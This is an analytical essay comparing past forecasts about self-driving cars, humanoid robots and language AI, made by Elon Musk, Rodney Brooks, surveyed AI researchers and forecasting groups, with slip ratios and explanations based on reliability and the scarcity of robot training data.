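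Some of Tesla's other products were more than a few months late. Musk aimed to install 1,000 Solar Roofs (roofs with solar cells built into the tiles) a week by the end of 2020, but Tesla managed about 32 a week in its best quarter. The Semi truck went into production in 2022 instead of 2019. Tesla unveiled a new Roadster sports car in 2017 for production in 2020, and now plans to build it in 2028. Musk said in January 2021 that Roadster production would start in 2022, but Hudson Labs has no row for the car in these years, so even this list isn't complete.

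Musk's forecasts were most accurate when Tesla was repeating something it had done before, such as opening another factory, and usually least accurate when it had to make a new technology work first. But experience did not always help. He predicted that Tesla's car sales would grow 20–30% in 2025, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk’s top 5 Tesla predictions for 2025 that didn’t happen*, but they fell.

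### How sure Musk was

Unlike most executives, Musk often says how confident he is. He did so in the following five forecasts, all of which failed. In February 2019 he was certain that Tesla's self-driving software would have all its features that year, and added, "That is not a question mark." He was "very confident" in April 2019 about robotaxis in 2020, "confident" in July 2020 about the basics of Level 5 that year, and "highly confident" in January 2021 about beating human drivers. In April 2025 he was "confident" that people in many American cities would be able to sleep in their Teslas by the end of the year.

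If "confident" means a chance of at least 80%, a calibrated forecaster would miss five independent forecasts in a row about once in 3,000 times (0.2⁵). These five were not independent, since the same problem made most of them fail, so the true chance is higher. But Musk could have learned from the first four failures that he was too confident.

He has been more modest at other times, admitting in October 2024 that he tends to be "a little optimistic" about timing. A month earlier, a US judge dismissed a lawsuit by investors who said his statements about self-driving had misled them. The judge accepted Tesla's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", but several of them named a year and an event that anyone could check.

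### Tesla's robotaxis by December 2026

Musk's short-term forecasts became more accurate once Tesla was close to launching a ride service. In January 2025 he said that Tesla would sell unsupervised rides in Austin in June. The rides began that month, but with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. In September he said these employees would be gone by the end of the year, and Tesla started running some cars without them about three weeks after that deadline. In January 2026 he expected production of the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, to start in April, and it did.

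His forecasts of scale did not improve. In July 2025 he said the service would probably reach half of the US population by the end of that year, though he also called this a goal. In April 2025 he predicted "millions of Teslas operating fully autonomously" in the second half of 2026. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, Tesla has 1,958 cars authorized for driverless use in Texas, where most of its service is. That is about 0.2% of the million robotaxis he forecast for 2020. The slip ratio for that forecast is now at least 4.4.

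Tesla now runs taxis without a supervisor on board in eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida, though it still puts a driver in its cars around San Francisco. In January Musk expected "dozens of major cities" by the end of the year. Tesla says its robotaxis have driven more than 10 million miles autonomously (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*, 2026), a distance Waymo covers in less than two weeks.

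At that meeting, on 3 December, Musk said Tesla would sell "a few" Cybercabs to customers before the end of the month. These would be the first Teslas built to drive their owners around without supervision. But when a Cybercab gets stuck, Tesla's staff currently move it remotely, and the software that would let owners do this themselves isn't finished.

### Optimus

Musk announced Tesla's humanoid robot in August 2021 and said there would probably be a prototype in 2022. He met that target, as Tesla showed a prototype walking on stage in September 2022. In January 2025 he expected Tesla to build several thousand Optimus robots that year, but Omdia estimates that it shipped a few hundred at most. *How Elon Musk's Promises for Self-Driving, AI and Robots Clashed With Reality* (Wayt, 2025) also lists robot manufacturing among the promises Musk failed to keep that year.

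By October 2026 Tesla had started building Optimus on a production line in Fremont, California, designed to make a million robots a year. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) notes that Tesla published no figures for output, orders or revenue. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the full rate of about 20,000 a week is at least a year away. Musk said the AI, the mechanical design and the durability all needed more work, because the robot must not wear out after a month of use. The hands are the hardest part because the fingers must be soft enough to handle delicate objects but still survive constant wear. To collect training data, Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practice tasks.

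In October Musk expected Tesla to deliver robots to other companies around the end of 2027, first for dangerous or repetitive industrial jobs. Six weeks later, at the shareholder meeting, he said that a useful robot made at scale should arrive around the fourth quarter of 2027, and that Optimus could be in homes in roughly a year.

The forecast for Optimus at scale looks about 13 months ahead. If Optimus takes 1.6 times as long as forecast, as with the late Tesla products and events of 2019–2022, it will arrive in the second half of 2028. If it takes about five times as long, as with Musk's early self-driving forecasts, it will arrive in 2032. The unsolved problems with its hands and AI make Optimus look more like self-driving than like another car factory, so a date well after 2028 seems more likely.

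### Brooks's way of writing forecasts

Brooks is an insider too. He co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and Rethink Robotics, which sold factories thousands of robots with humanlike upper bodies. His current company, Robust AI, makes wheeled robots for warehouses, so he has a commercial reason to doubt robots with legs. In *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) explains that people tend to underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after its first demonstration.

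Brooks uses three labels. "NET 2028" means no earlier than 2028, "BY 2031" means no later than 2031, and "NIML" means not in his lifetime, which he defines as not before 2050, just after his 95th birthday.

Most of Brooks's forecasts are NET ("no earlier than") forecasts. Such a forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the stated date, so it is easy to get right when progress is slow. In 2018 he wrote that electric cars would make up 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027, which some readers thought very pessimistic. In 2025 the share was below 8.5%, so the forecast is almost certain to hold, but Brooks now calls it "probably wildly optimistic".

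| Milestone | Brooks's date | By December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis with fixed stops in a major US city | NET 2021 | San Francisco in June 2022; Phoenix's suburbs in October 2020 | Hit; three months too pessimistic if suburbs count |
| Similar taxis in ten major US cities | NET 2025 | Waymo reached ten in 2026 | Hit |
| Similar taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | About 15 areas | Not due |
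| Driverless taxis with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points | NET 2032 | San Francisco, open to everyone since June 2024 | Miss, about 7.5 years too pessimistic; disputed |
| Robot that gets around almost any US home, in a lab | NET 2026 | None by mid-2026 | Hit |
| Robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house, in a lab | NET 2025 | None by mid-2026 | Hit |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | No | Not due |
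| Conversational agent with long-term context, in a lab | NET 2023 | ChatGPT came out in November 2022 without lasting memory | Hit, narrowly |
| The same agent in general use | 2025 | Chatbots that remember earlier conversations | Hit; too optimistic by Brooks's own reading |

Six of Brooks's seven forecasts with a verdict are hits. Pessimism alone doesn't explain this, because a forecast of "not before 2050" for every item would have been right only about the two robot demonstrations. He expected simple driverless taxis and better conversational software before capable home robots, and they arrived in that order.

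### Taxis: the forecast for 2032

Waymo's service in San Francisco looks much like the one Brooks did not expect before 2032. He concedes that it "looks and feels like this" and arrived eight years early, but he doesn't accept that his forecast failed, because remote staff help the cars. This defense is weak, as it is for the executives' forecasts. His 2018 wording did not mention remote assistance. When he decided in mid-2026 to count remotely assisted services toward his fifty-city forecast, he did not do the same for his 2032 forecast, where the change would have counted against it.

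Brooks's better defense is that his forecast specified arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, like those of an ordinary taxi. In two dozen rides in 2025, Waymo chose where to pick him up and rarely dropped him right at his house. That is a real limitation, though many passengers would probably still call the service a taxi.

Brooks also underestimated Tesla. In January 2026 he wrote that it was "not on a path to becoming a real service" and that a taxi without a steering wheel was years away from realistic deployment. Tesla started running taxis without a supervisor that month, and Cybercabs began carrying paying passengers in Austin in September.

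Brooks published five forecasts in 2025 for the decade to January 2036. One is that Waymo and Amazon's Zoox alone will decide whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States. That forecast now looks weaker. In November 2026 Tesla overtook Waymo in the number of driverless cars registered in Texas, although not all registered cars carry passengers, and Waymo drives far more miles.

In one case Brooks was too optimistic because he had believed Musk, and he writes, "I got suckered by his hype." Brooks's 2018 forecast for ten cities assumed that the taxis would also serve as ordinary cars with drivers, as Musk had promised Tesla owners. Brooks now thinks this is unlikely before 2050.

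### Home robots and hands

Brooks's forecasts about home robots have held up because the robots have progressed so little. He predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot before 2026 that could handle the steps, clutter and narrow gaps of a typical American home, and in July 2026 he still knew of no such demonstration. He excludes small four-legged robots, some of which can climb stairs, because they are unsafe around children and can do nothing useful in a house. This exclusion, which was not in the 2018 forecast, makes it easier to count the forecast as correct.

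He expected an expensive product of this kind no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035, and he now thinks even these dates may be too optimistic. The chief executive of a humanoid company, whom he doesn't name, has forecast that 10% of American households will have a humanoid by 2030. The two forecasts are nearly incompatible, so one will probably be badly wrong.

Brooks thinks the most useful progress in gripping since 2018 has come from suction cups, which can now pick objects out of a jumbled pile much better than any robot hand with fingers. In 2025 he forecast that the dexterity of robots in use would remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. "Pathetic" is too vague for the forecast to be judged strictly, but Tesla, which disagrees with him about almost everything else, also names the hand as one of its hardest problems.

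### What Brooks made of language models

Brooks grades himself too harshly on conversational agents. In January 2026 he wrote that he had been too optimistic in expecting one with long-term context by 2025, and that language models still needed some form of memory for past events. But by then ChatGPT had for months been able to draw on a user's earlier conversations. Its memory is patchier than a person's, but he had not forecast human-level memory.

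He grades another of his forecasts too generously. In 2018 he wrote that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that someone had already published papers on it. He counts large language models as that thing, because they became famous in 2023 and rest on a 2017 paper. He admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea it would be language models. However, language models are deep neural networks, so they aren't "beyond deep learning", and on a strict reading the forecast is still open.

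Brooks's January 2026 remarks about language models have become outdated faster than his forecasts about robots. He wrote that a language model gives "something that sounds like an answer" and that more training does not necessarily help, whereas "boxing things in does". He recalled that ChatGPT had invented plausible names for nonexistent software functions the first time he used it. He accepted that coding assistants had made real progress, but called this a narrow field.

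As of December 2026, language models often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. A proof checker would reject text that only sounds right. Models still invent facts, and they are much more useful when other programs test their code or check their proofs, which supports Brooks's point about boxing them in. But further training has also made the models themselves far more capable.

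His 2025 forecast about language models has not done well so far either. He predicted that the key to deployments that are not annoying, dangerous or stupid would be models that can explain which data led to an answer. Chatbots can link to web pages they have looked up but generally can't trace an answer to their training data, yet more than a billion people use AI.

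## Researchers and forecasters who predicted both robots and language

Musk and Brooks both made forecasts about several fields, but they are only two people, and each had a company to defend. Surveys of AI researchers allow a cleaner comparison. Hundreds of researchers, most of whom had nothing to sell, estimated in the same weeks when machines would be able to do robot tasks and language tasks, and they were asked the same kind of question about both.

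### Three surveys with the same questions

In May and June 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and four colleagues sent a survey to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports 352 replies, a response rate of 21%. About 82% of the respondents worked at universities and 21% in industry, so a few did both. The survey covered 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Each person estimated dates for only some of them, so each milestone received between 24 and 52 answers.

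AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated nearly all the questions. It went to about 4,271 researchers in summer 2022 and drew 738 replies (17%). A third, much larger round followed in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports 2,778 replies (15%) from people who had published in six leading venues.

With response rates this low, people with strong views about the future of AI could have dominated the sample. The organizers tried to prevent this by keeping the invitations vague and, in 2023, by paying respondents $50. Only 7.6% of that year's respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when machines would match people, so most were not enthusiasts. People from industry were less likely to reply than academics, which makes the sample more useful for comparing with company leaders.

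The survey asked about milestones in two ways. Some respondents gave the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI would do a task. Others were given numbers of years, such as ten, and estimated the chance that AI would do the task within each period. Someone with a settled view should give matching answers in both forms. To get a single date, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves and took the year in which the average reached 50%.

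### Laundry, Lego and theorems

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander graded the 2016 survey in 2023. He used the median year by which respondents gave each milestone a 50% chance, so his dates differ from the combined ones, sometimes by several years. The table gives both. Its first three rows are the only milestones of the 32 that need a robot's body, and the other four need language, code or mathematics.

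| Task | 2016 survey, Alexander's date | 2016 survey, both forms | 2022 survey, Alexander's date | Reached | Slip ratio of the 2016 dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2021.5 | 2022 | 2027 | Apparently not yet | at least 1.9 |
| Assemble any Lego set | 2026 | 2024 | 2027 | Apparently not yet | at least 1.05 or 1.25 |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km | 2026 | 2028 | 2032 | April 2026 | 1.0 or 0.8 |
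| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2026 | 2025 | 2023 | 1.0 or 0.7 |
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2024 | 2025 | 2021 | 0.5 or 0.6 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2050 | 2027 | Nov 2025 | 0.3 |
| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2059 | 2037 | 2026 | 0.2 |

Laundry is the clearest miss. The researchers expected robots to be able to fold it within about five and a half years, and more than ten have passed. Robots now fold clothes, even in customers' homes in Beijing, but slowly, and none seems to keep up with a shop employee. The survey was about what would be feasible, which is an easier test than having a product on sale, so market conditions can't explain the delay.

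The Lego milestone requires a robot with general-purpose hardware to build any set it receives from the printed instructions, and some sets have thousands of pieces. Robots have built small Lego models, but that falls well short of the milestone. The later of the two dates, ten years after the survey, passed in June 2026.

On running speed, however, the researchers of 2016 were almost exactly right, and those of 2022, who expected robots to outrun the best human runners in 2032, were too cautious. In April 2025 the fastest humanoid in Beijing's half-marathon for robots needed 2 hours and 40 minutes. A year later a humanoid built by the Chinese phone maker Honor finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, more than six minutes faster than any person has run the distance. At that pace it covers 5 km in just under 12 minutes, while the best human runners need more than 12 and a half. It ran in its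 own lane on closed roads and not alongside a record holder, so a strict judge could still ask for a proper race.

The largest forecasting errors were about mathematics. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's Putnam problems, on which the best student had scored 90. A year later, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem from 1859, found while working with the company's model Claude. The forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) had already written in August, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, that language models could solve important open problems in mathematics.

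The accuracy of the theorem forecast depends somewhat on how the milestone is worded. Alexander shortens it to proving theorems as difficult as those in top journals, and AI did that about 40 years ahead of his date. In the full version, the AI must prove such theorems "routinely and autonomously" and also think of them itself. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't meet that standard, because people had posed the problem long before and a mathematician took part in the proof. But AI is close to meeting even the full version, with more than thirty years left before the forecast date.

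These seven rows mostly fit the usual account, in which people expect robots too early and language AI too late. But robots learned to walk on time, and only using their hands came late. AI also managed the school essay, the purest language task in the table, in the year Alexander gives for it.

The other 25 milestones, all of them software, weaken the pattern further. In 2023 Alexander marked five milestones as overdue and unmet. One was laundry, but the other four were software: phone banking as good as a human operator's, and three kinds of computer game (*StarCraft*, *Angry Birds*, and Atari games after only 20 minutes of practice). The researchers had been 90% sure that AI would beat people at *Angry Birds* by then. Needing a robot therefore isn't the only thing that makes a task take longer than experts expect.

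### "Just right" in 2016, far too late in 2022

Alexander's overall grade for the 2016 survey was "just right". He counted six milestones that arrived before their median date and six that were late. (His own dates seem to give eight late ones, but three of those were late by a year or less.) Five of the six early ones involve language or code:

- transcribing speech in varied accents
- writing simple Python
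- answering open-ended questions with the help of the web
- answering questions that have no settled answer
- explaining an AI's moves in a computer game

The remaining one was constructing a video of a scene from a new angle.

The 2022 survey was far less accurate. By Alexander's count, nine milestones had arrived earlier than its respondents expected and none on time or late. The respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. Some had already happened before the survey. For example, a program had beaten professional poker players in 2019, but the respondents expected a machine good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027.

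Milestones that AI had already met could have confused respondents, who may have assumed that a question about the future must concern something not yet done. ChatGPT allows a test that avoids this problem. It came out about four months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges ruled that it met five milestones that no AI had met before. The researchers had expected those five to take four, five, five, nine and ten years. They were hardly better at predicting the order in which AI would master the tasks. Alexander puts the correlation between the predicted and actual order at 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

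Much the same kind of people forecast well in 2016 and badly in 2022. Alexander's explanation is that they gave a number of years that sounded reasonable rather than really estimating a date. They might say a few years for an easy task, five to ten for a medium one and fifty for a hard one. If people say "six years" whenever they are asked, their 2016 answer points to 2022 and their 2022 answer to 2028. If a machine first does the task in 2023, the first answer is off by one year and the second by five, so the first group looks much more accurate although both did the same thing.

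He tested this by checking how far each forecast date had moved between the surveys. Without news, the dates would not have moved if respondents had kept to them, but would have moved six years if respondents had kept predicting the same number of years ahead. The median movement was three years.

The dates support him even more strongly. In his table for 2016, 15 of the 32 medians are exactly 2026, ten years away. In the table for 2022, 16 of the 32 are exactly 2027, five years away. The 2022 median was five years for laundry, Lego, the Putnam competition, phone banking and a fake Taylor Swift song. Answers like these contain little information about which task is harder.

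In 2022, researchers thought some robot tasks and much of the software were about as far away as they had seemed in 2016. Between the surveys, the forecast date for laundry became five and a half years later, and the date for the race became six years later. The dates for learning a new computer game, sorting long lists of numbers and answering questions that have no settled answer also became six years later, while the date for Lego became only one year later. Forecasts for mathematics and fiction became much earlier, by 24 years for the Putnam competition, 29 for publishable theorems and 14 for a bestselling novel. Researchers may have been responding to news about language models, but their mathematics forecasts were still too late.

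In late 2019, between the two surveys, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues went back to the people who had answered in 2016 and could match 49 of them (*Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*, 2022). That group's date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2062 to 2076, a delay of 14 years in little more than three, though with so few people this could be chance. Among the researchers who were new in 2019, the date for a bestselling novel was 25 years earlier than before, at 2034. They were also more optimistic about Lego, so they did not separate robotics from language either.

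Events since 2023 have made Alexander's "just right" harder to defend. He could not yet grade the two mathematics milestones, because they were forecast to be decades away. Both have since been met much earlier than forecast, and they are the largest errors in his table. Nine of the milestones he marked as unmet were forecast for 2026. Of these, the 5 km race was met on time, but Lego apparently was not. The 2016 researchers' forecasts still look good for tasks they expected within about ten years, but their longer-range forecasts were much too late, at least in mathematics.

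His verdict on 2022 has held up better. The Putnam result came before 2027, that survey's date for it. The theorems came 11 years before their forecast date, and the running robot came six years before its date. The survey's next dates for robots, for laundry and Lego, fall in the summer of 2027.

The researchers who answered in October 2023 had seen ChatGPT, and they moved 21 of the 32 dates earlier and 11 later. The average change was one year. They expected robots to fold laundry within ten years, but thought AI would need more than ten to produce a publishable machine-learning study, prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals or solve a famous unsolved problem. They also put house wiring, a robot task added that year, more than ten years away. Three years later, AI was further along in mathematics research than in folding laundry.

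### How wording moves the dates

Researchers gave earlier dates when they filled in years than when they filled in probabilities, although the two question forms should give the same result. In 2023, they estimated when a machine would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those who filled in years put a 50% chance 17 years away, compared with 34 years for those who filled in probabilities. Grace and colleagues found the same tendency in all three surveys, and Zhang and colleagues found it in 2019.

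The wording of the question matters even more. In 2016, some respondents estimated when machines could do all *tasks* better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated when machines could do all *occupations*. The combined answers were 45 years for tasks and 122 for occupations. Since occupations consist of tasks, a 77-year gap makes little sense, yet in 2023 the gap was still about 70 years. Respondents asked about occupations had first estimated when four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, would be automated, and thinking about real jobs may have made full automation seem further off.

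For the robot and language tasks, question wording has a smaller effect. Laundry and the Putnam competition get nearly the same dates under either wording. But the forecast for the school essay is either 2023, which was correct, or 2026, three years too late, and the forecast for Lego is either 2024 or 2026. Wording could therefore explain a gap of two or three years between a robot task and a language task, but not the gap between laundry, which is still not done after almost twice the forecast time, and theorems, which were done in a fifth of the forecast time.

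### The tournament of 2022

Few AI researchers have practice in forecasting, but the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included people who do. From the summer to the end of October 2022, 169 participants made forecasts, including probabilities, about long-term dangers to humanity and related events. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, and 89 were experts in fields such as AI, biology or nuclear weapons. They worked in teams, exchanged arguments and earned rewards for accuracy and for persuading others.

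For one question, superforecasters and experts predicted when an "advanced AI" would exist that could pass as human in a two-hour test, answer expert questions in many fields, solve programming problems from job interviews and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. The definition doesn't require a robot. Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, gives a median date of 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the experts. The forecasts closed on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

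In 2025 the institute scored the tournament's short-term questions. Four concerned AI's performance on tests of competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts, and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters had given the results that AI achieved a 9.7% chance, and the AI experts had given them 24.6%. For the general knowledge test alone, the figures were 7.2% and 25%. The superforecasters expected AI to win Olympiad gold in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, with 35 of 42 points, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The slip ratio for the Olympiad forecasts is therefore about 0.2 for the superforecasters and 0.4 for the experts.

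The four questions all depended on the same language models, so this is closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. It still shows that practiced forecasters expected language AI to arrive later than it did, and that people who knew the field did better. According to Hadshar's summary of the teams' notes, one reason for the caution was that some members took "the long view" that AI had existed for about 75 years and had disappointed many optimists. Remembering such failures is useful in most fields, but here it led careful people to discount the progress they could already see.

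In 2025 de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and he doubted that they were the right tool. By August 2026 he thought they were close. He now works with a company that makes AI forecasters, so he has a reason to say so. But the Forecasting Research Institute had announced in July that AI agents and skilled people were statistically indistinguishable on its test.

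Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast and accurate users get more weight, comes closer to comparing the fields. Alexander describes two of its questions about general AI. The easier one requires only tasks a program can do, such as passing a school exam and playing a video game. The harder one includes assembling a Lego set. Hadshar reports that at the end of October 2022, users expected the easier version in 2028 and the harder one in 2040. The Lego task may account for some of the 12-year gap, but the harder version also requires expert-level answers and programming, so the gap can't be read as a forecast about robots.

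### Forecasts for 2025

In a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, 421 people predicted around the start of 2025 what AI would achieve by the end of that year. The research group Epoch AI scored the forecasts with the organizers. The respondents were readers of the site's newsletter and its posts on X, and most had worked in or studied AI for a few years at most. They were unusually optimistic as a group, and half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030.

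| Question | Level known at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench; experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Hacking competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
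| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on the first five rows, which are benchmarks (fixed sets of problems with a score). Two median forecasts were almost exactly right, and only the one for hacking was off by as much as 20 points. Four of the five results were above the forecast, two of them only just, so even this group was a little too cautious. Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and those who expected them later.

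Respondents were less accurate about AI's effects on the world. Revenue was nearly twice what they forecast, partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. The three companies' revenue rate was already about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. They overestimated public concern, expecting it to be about three times as common as it was.

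For three more questions, respondents gave the probability that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from its own models in hacking, in acting independently, and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The median probabilities were 60%, 65% and 30%, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier score is (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few for a firm judgment, and the ratings depend partly on the company's decisions. The largest error was on weapons, where respondents doubted that a chatbot could give a beginner useful help.

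None of these questions involved a robot. But the respondents' date for machines that do everything better than people seems to include physical work, so half of them have in effect forecast that robots will do every manual job, including folding laundry and wiring houses, by 2030. They are far more optimistic about robots than the researchers of 2023.

### The same spring, in companies and universities

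The people in these surveys made some of the same errors as company leaders. The 2016 researchers' forecast for laundry had a slip ratio of at least 1.9, about the same as the typical car or technology executive's forecast for driverless cars. Academics with no robots to sell also expected robots too early, at least for robot hands, so a wish to sell robots can't be the whole reason for the error.

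However, when executives and researchers made similar forecasts at the same time, the executives were more optimistic. In June 2016, while Grace's survey was open, Ron said Otto's self-driving trucks were less than five years away, and Musk said complete autonomy was less than two years away. The researchers' forecast for AI truck drivers was 2027, about eleven years away. Part of the difference is that the researchers were forecasting something harder, trucks that drive better and more cheaply than people. Their forecast could still prove correct, although Otto no longer exists.

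The contrast was the same for chatbots. Microsoft and Facebook had presented theirs a few weeks before the survey, but the researchers thought software as good as a human phone-banking operator was six to eight years away. The bots of 2016 failed, which was consistent with that estimate.

The researchers also gave a date for the essay, which no executive in this record did. But nobody had asked leaders to give a year for each of 32 tasks, and as far as anyone can tell, they were no more pessimistic about language in 2016 than researchers were.

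Insiders had been less accurate than outsiders about driverless trucks, but in the early 2020s the people closest to language models seem to have underestimated the pace of progress less than everyone else did. Gates was roughly two years too pessimistic about the biology exam, while researchers surveyed in the summer of 2022 expected it to take four to ten years for AI to do things that ChatGPT did before the end of the year. Altman's 2021 forecast about legal documents and medical advice was off by three years. In the tournament, the AI experts were also less wrong than the superforecasters.

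## Why robots ran late and language models ran early

Academics made some of the same mistakes as company leaders, so part of the difference between the fields must come from the technology. A good explanation also has to cover the exceptions. Robots learned to run by the predicted date, robot vacuum cleaners sold well while humanoids did not, and speech recognition fell behind forecasts for twenty years before language models arrived sooner than almost anyone expected.

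### Reliability

A demonstration has to work once, a product has to work nearly every time, and most useful jobs take many steps. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the job. A job of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
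| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An audience watching one ten-step demonstration can hardly tell a robot that gets each step right 99% of the time from one that does so 99.99% of the time. Over 100 steps, the first robot fails almost two times in three, and the second fails one time in a hundred. To get from the first to the second, engineers have to remove 99 of every 100 errors, and the audience can't tell from the demonstration how long that will take.

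Driving demands far more than 99.99%. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, worked out how far self-driving cars would have to go without killing anyone to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A car exactly that dangerous gets through one mile without a death with probability R = 1 − 0.0000000109, and through n miles with probability Rⁿ. For 95% confidence, the chance that such a car has a clean record by luck must fall to 5%:

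Rⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(R) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. By the end of 2015, Google's fleet had covered 1.3 million miles, less than half a percent of that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, over which about 96 deaths would occur. Waymo's cars now drive 275 million miles in about 46 weeks, but no carmaker that forecast self-driving cars for 2020 or 2021 had a fleet anywhere near as large.

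This calculation explains why nobody could prove that the cars were safe, but it doesn't fully explain why they were late, since Waymo opened its service in 2020 with far fewer miles. Companies can also learn a lot from less serious accidents. There were 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so the same formula requires only about 4 million miles without an injury. Reliability doesn't explain well why laundry-folding robots were late, because a badly folded shirt hurts nobody. It does fit the robot vacuum cleaner, which can clean a corner tomorrow if it misses it today.

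A chatbot user can ignore a bad answer or ask again, but a passenger in a self-driving car can't ignore a wrong turn into oncoming traffic. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that coding assistants spread despite their mistakes because programmers review the code before using it.

Checking a machine's work helps only if it takes less time than doing the work. If dictation software gets 95% of words right, it transcribes a 20-word sentence without a mistake only 36% of the time, and correcting the other sentences may take longer than typing. Poor reliability may therefore have held back speech recognition in Gates's time too.

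### The robot data gap

People had been putting text on the internet for decades, so the developers of language models could copy it. A robot has to learn which movements of its motors lead to which results, and hardly anyone had recorded that.

Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model, while the largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of contained about one year of data. Most such robot data comes from remote operation, in which a person repeatedly steers a robot through a task such as folding a towel. Goldberg wrote that, at that rate, a general-purpose robot would be ready in 100,000 years.

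Simulation is much faster, and works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but it works badly for hands because gripping depends on friction, small deformations and the exact points of contact. An error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water. This is the best explanation so far for why robots met forecasts for running but still can't fold laundry as fast as a shop employee.

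Goldberg's explanation is more convincing than his headline number, which assumes that nobody will collect data any faster. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose package-sorting machines had by then collected 22 years of data in four years. But nearly all of that data is about packages, and variety matters more than hours. According to research reviewed in *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026), robots cope better with unfamiliar places as their training covers more places and objects, while repeating a task in the same place soon stops helping.

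Brooks made a different objection, which more video would not resolve. In a September 2025 essay, he argued that people handle objects largely by touch, and that engineers have no established way of recording touch as they do sound and images.

Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, are more hopeful. They believe that large amounts of data will give humanoids such skills within a few years, according to The Robot Report. Since 2025 companies have mostly tried to gather this data by recording people instead of robots. Xiaomi (2026) used handheld grippers, and the startup Generalist gave people wearable devices. Nvidia recorded video together with head and hand movements (O'Shei, 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*).

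| Collection | Hours | If played non-stop | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROID, a robot dataset | 350 | 15 days | Robots |
| Xiaomi, in private homes | 7,200 | 10 months | Robots |
| HubEgo-100K, first release | 10,124 | 14 months | People at work, filmed from the head |
| Xiaomi, handheld grippers | 100,000 | 11 years | People using grippers |
| Generalist | 500,000 | 57 years | People wearing devices |
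| Nvidia | 1,000,000 | 114 years | People's head and hand movements |

The table shows why companies switched. Fifty people needed 12 months to collect DROID's 350 hours, whereas HubEgo's 12,227 contributors wore phones on their heads while doing their normal work.

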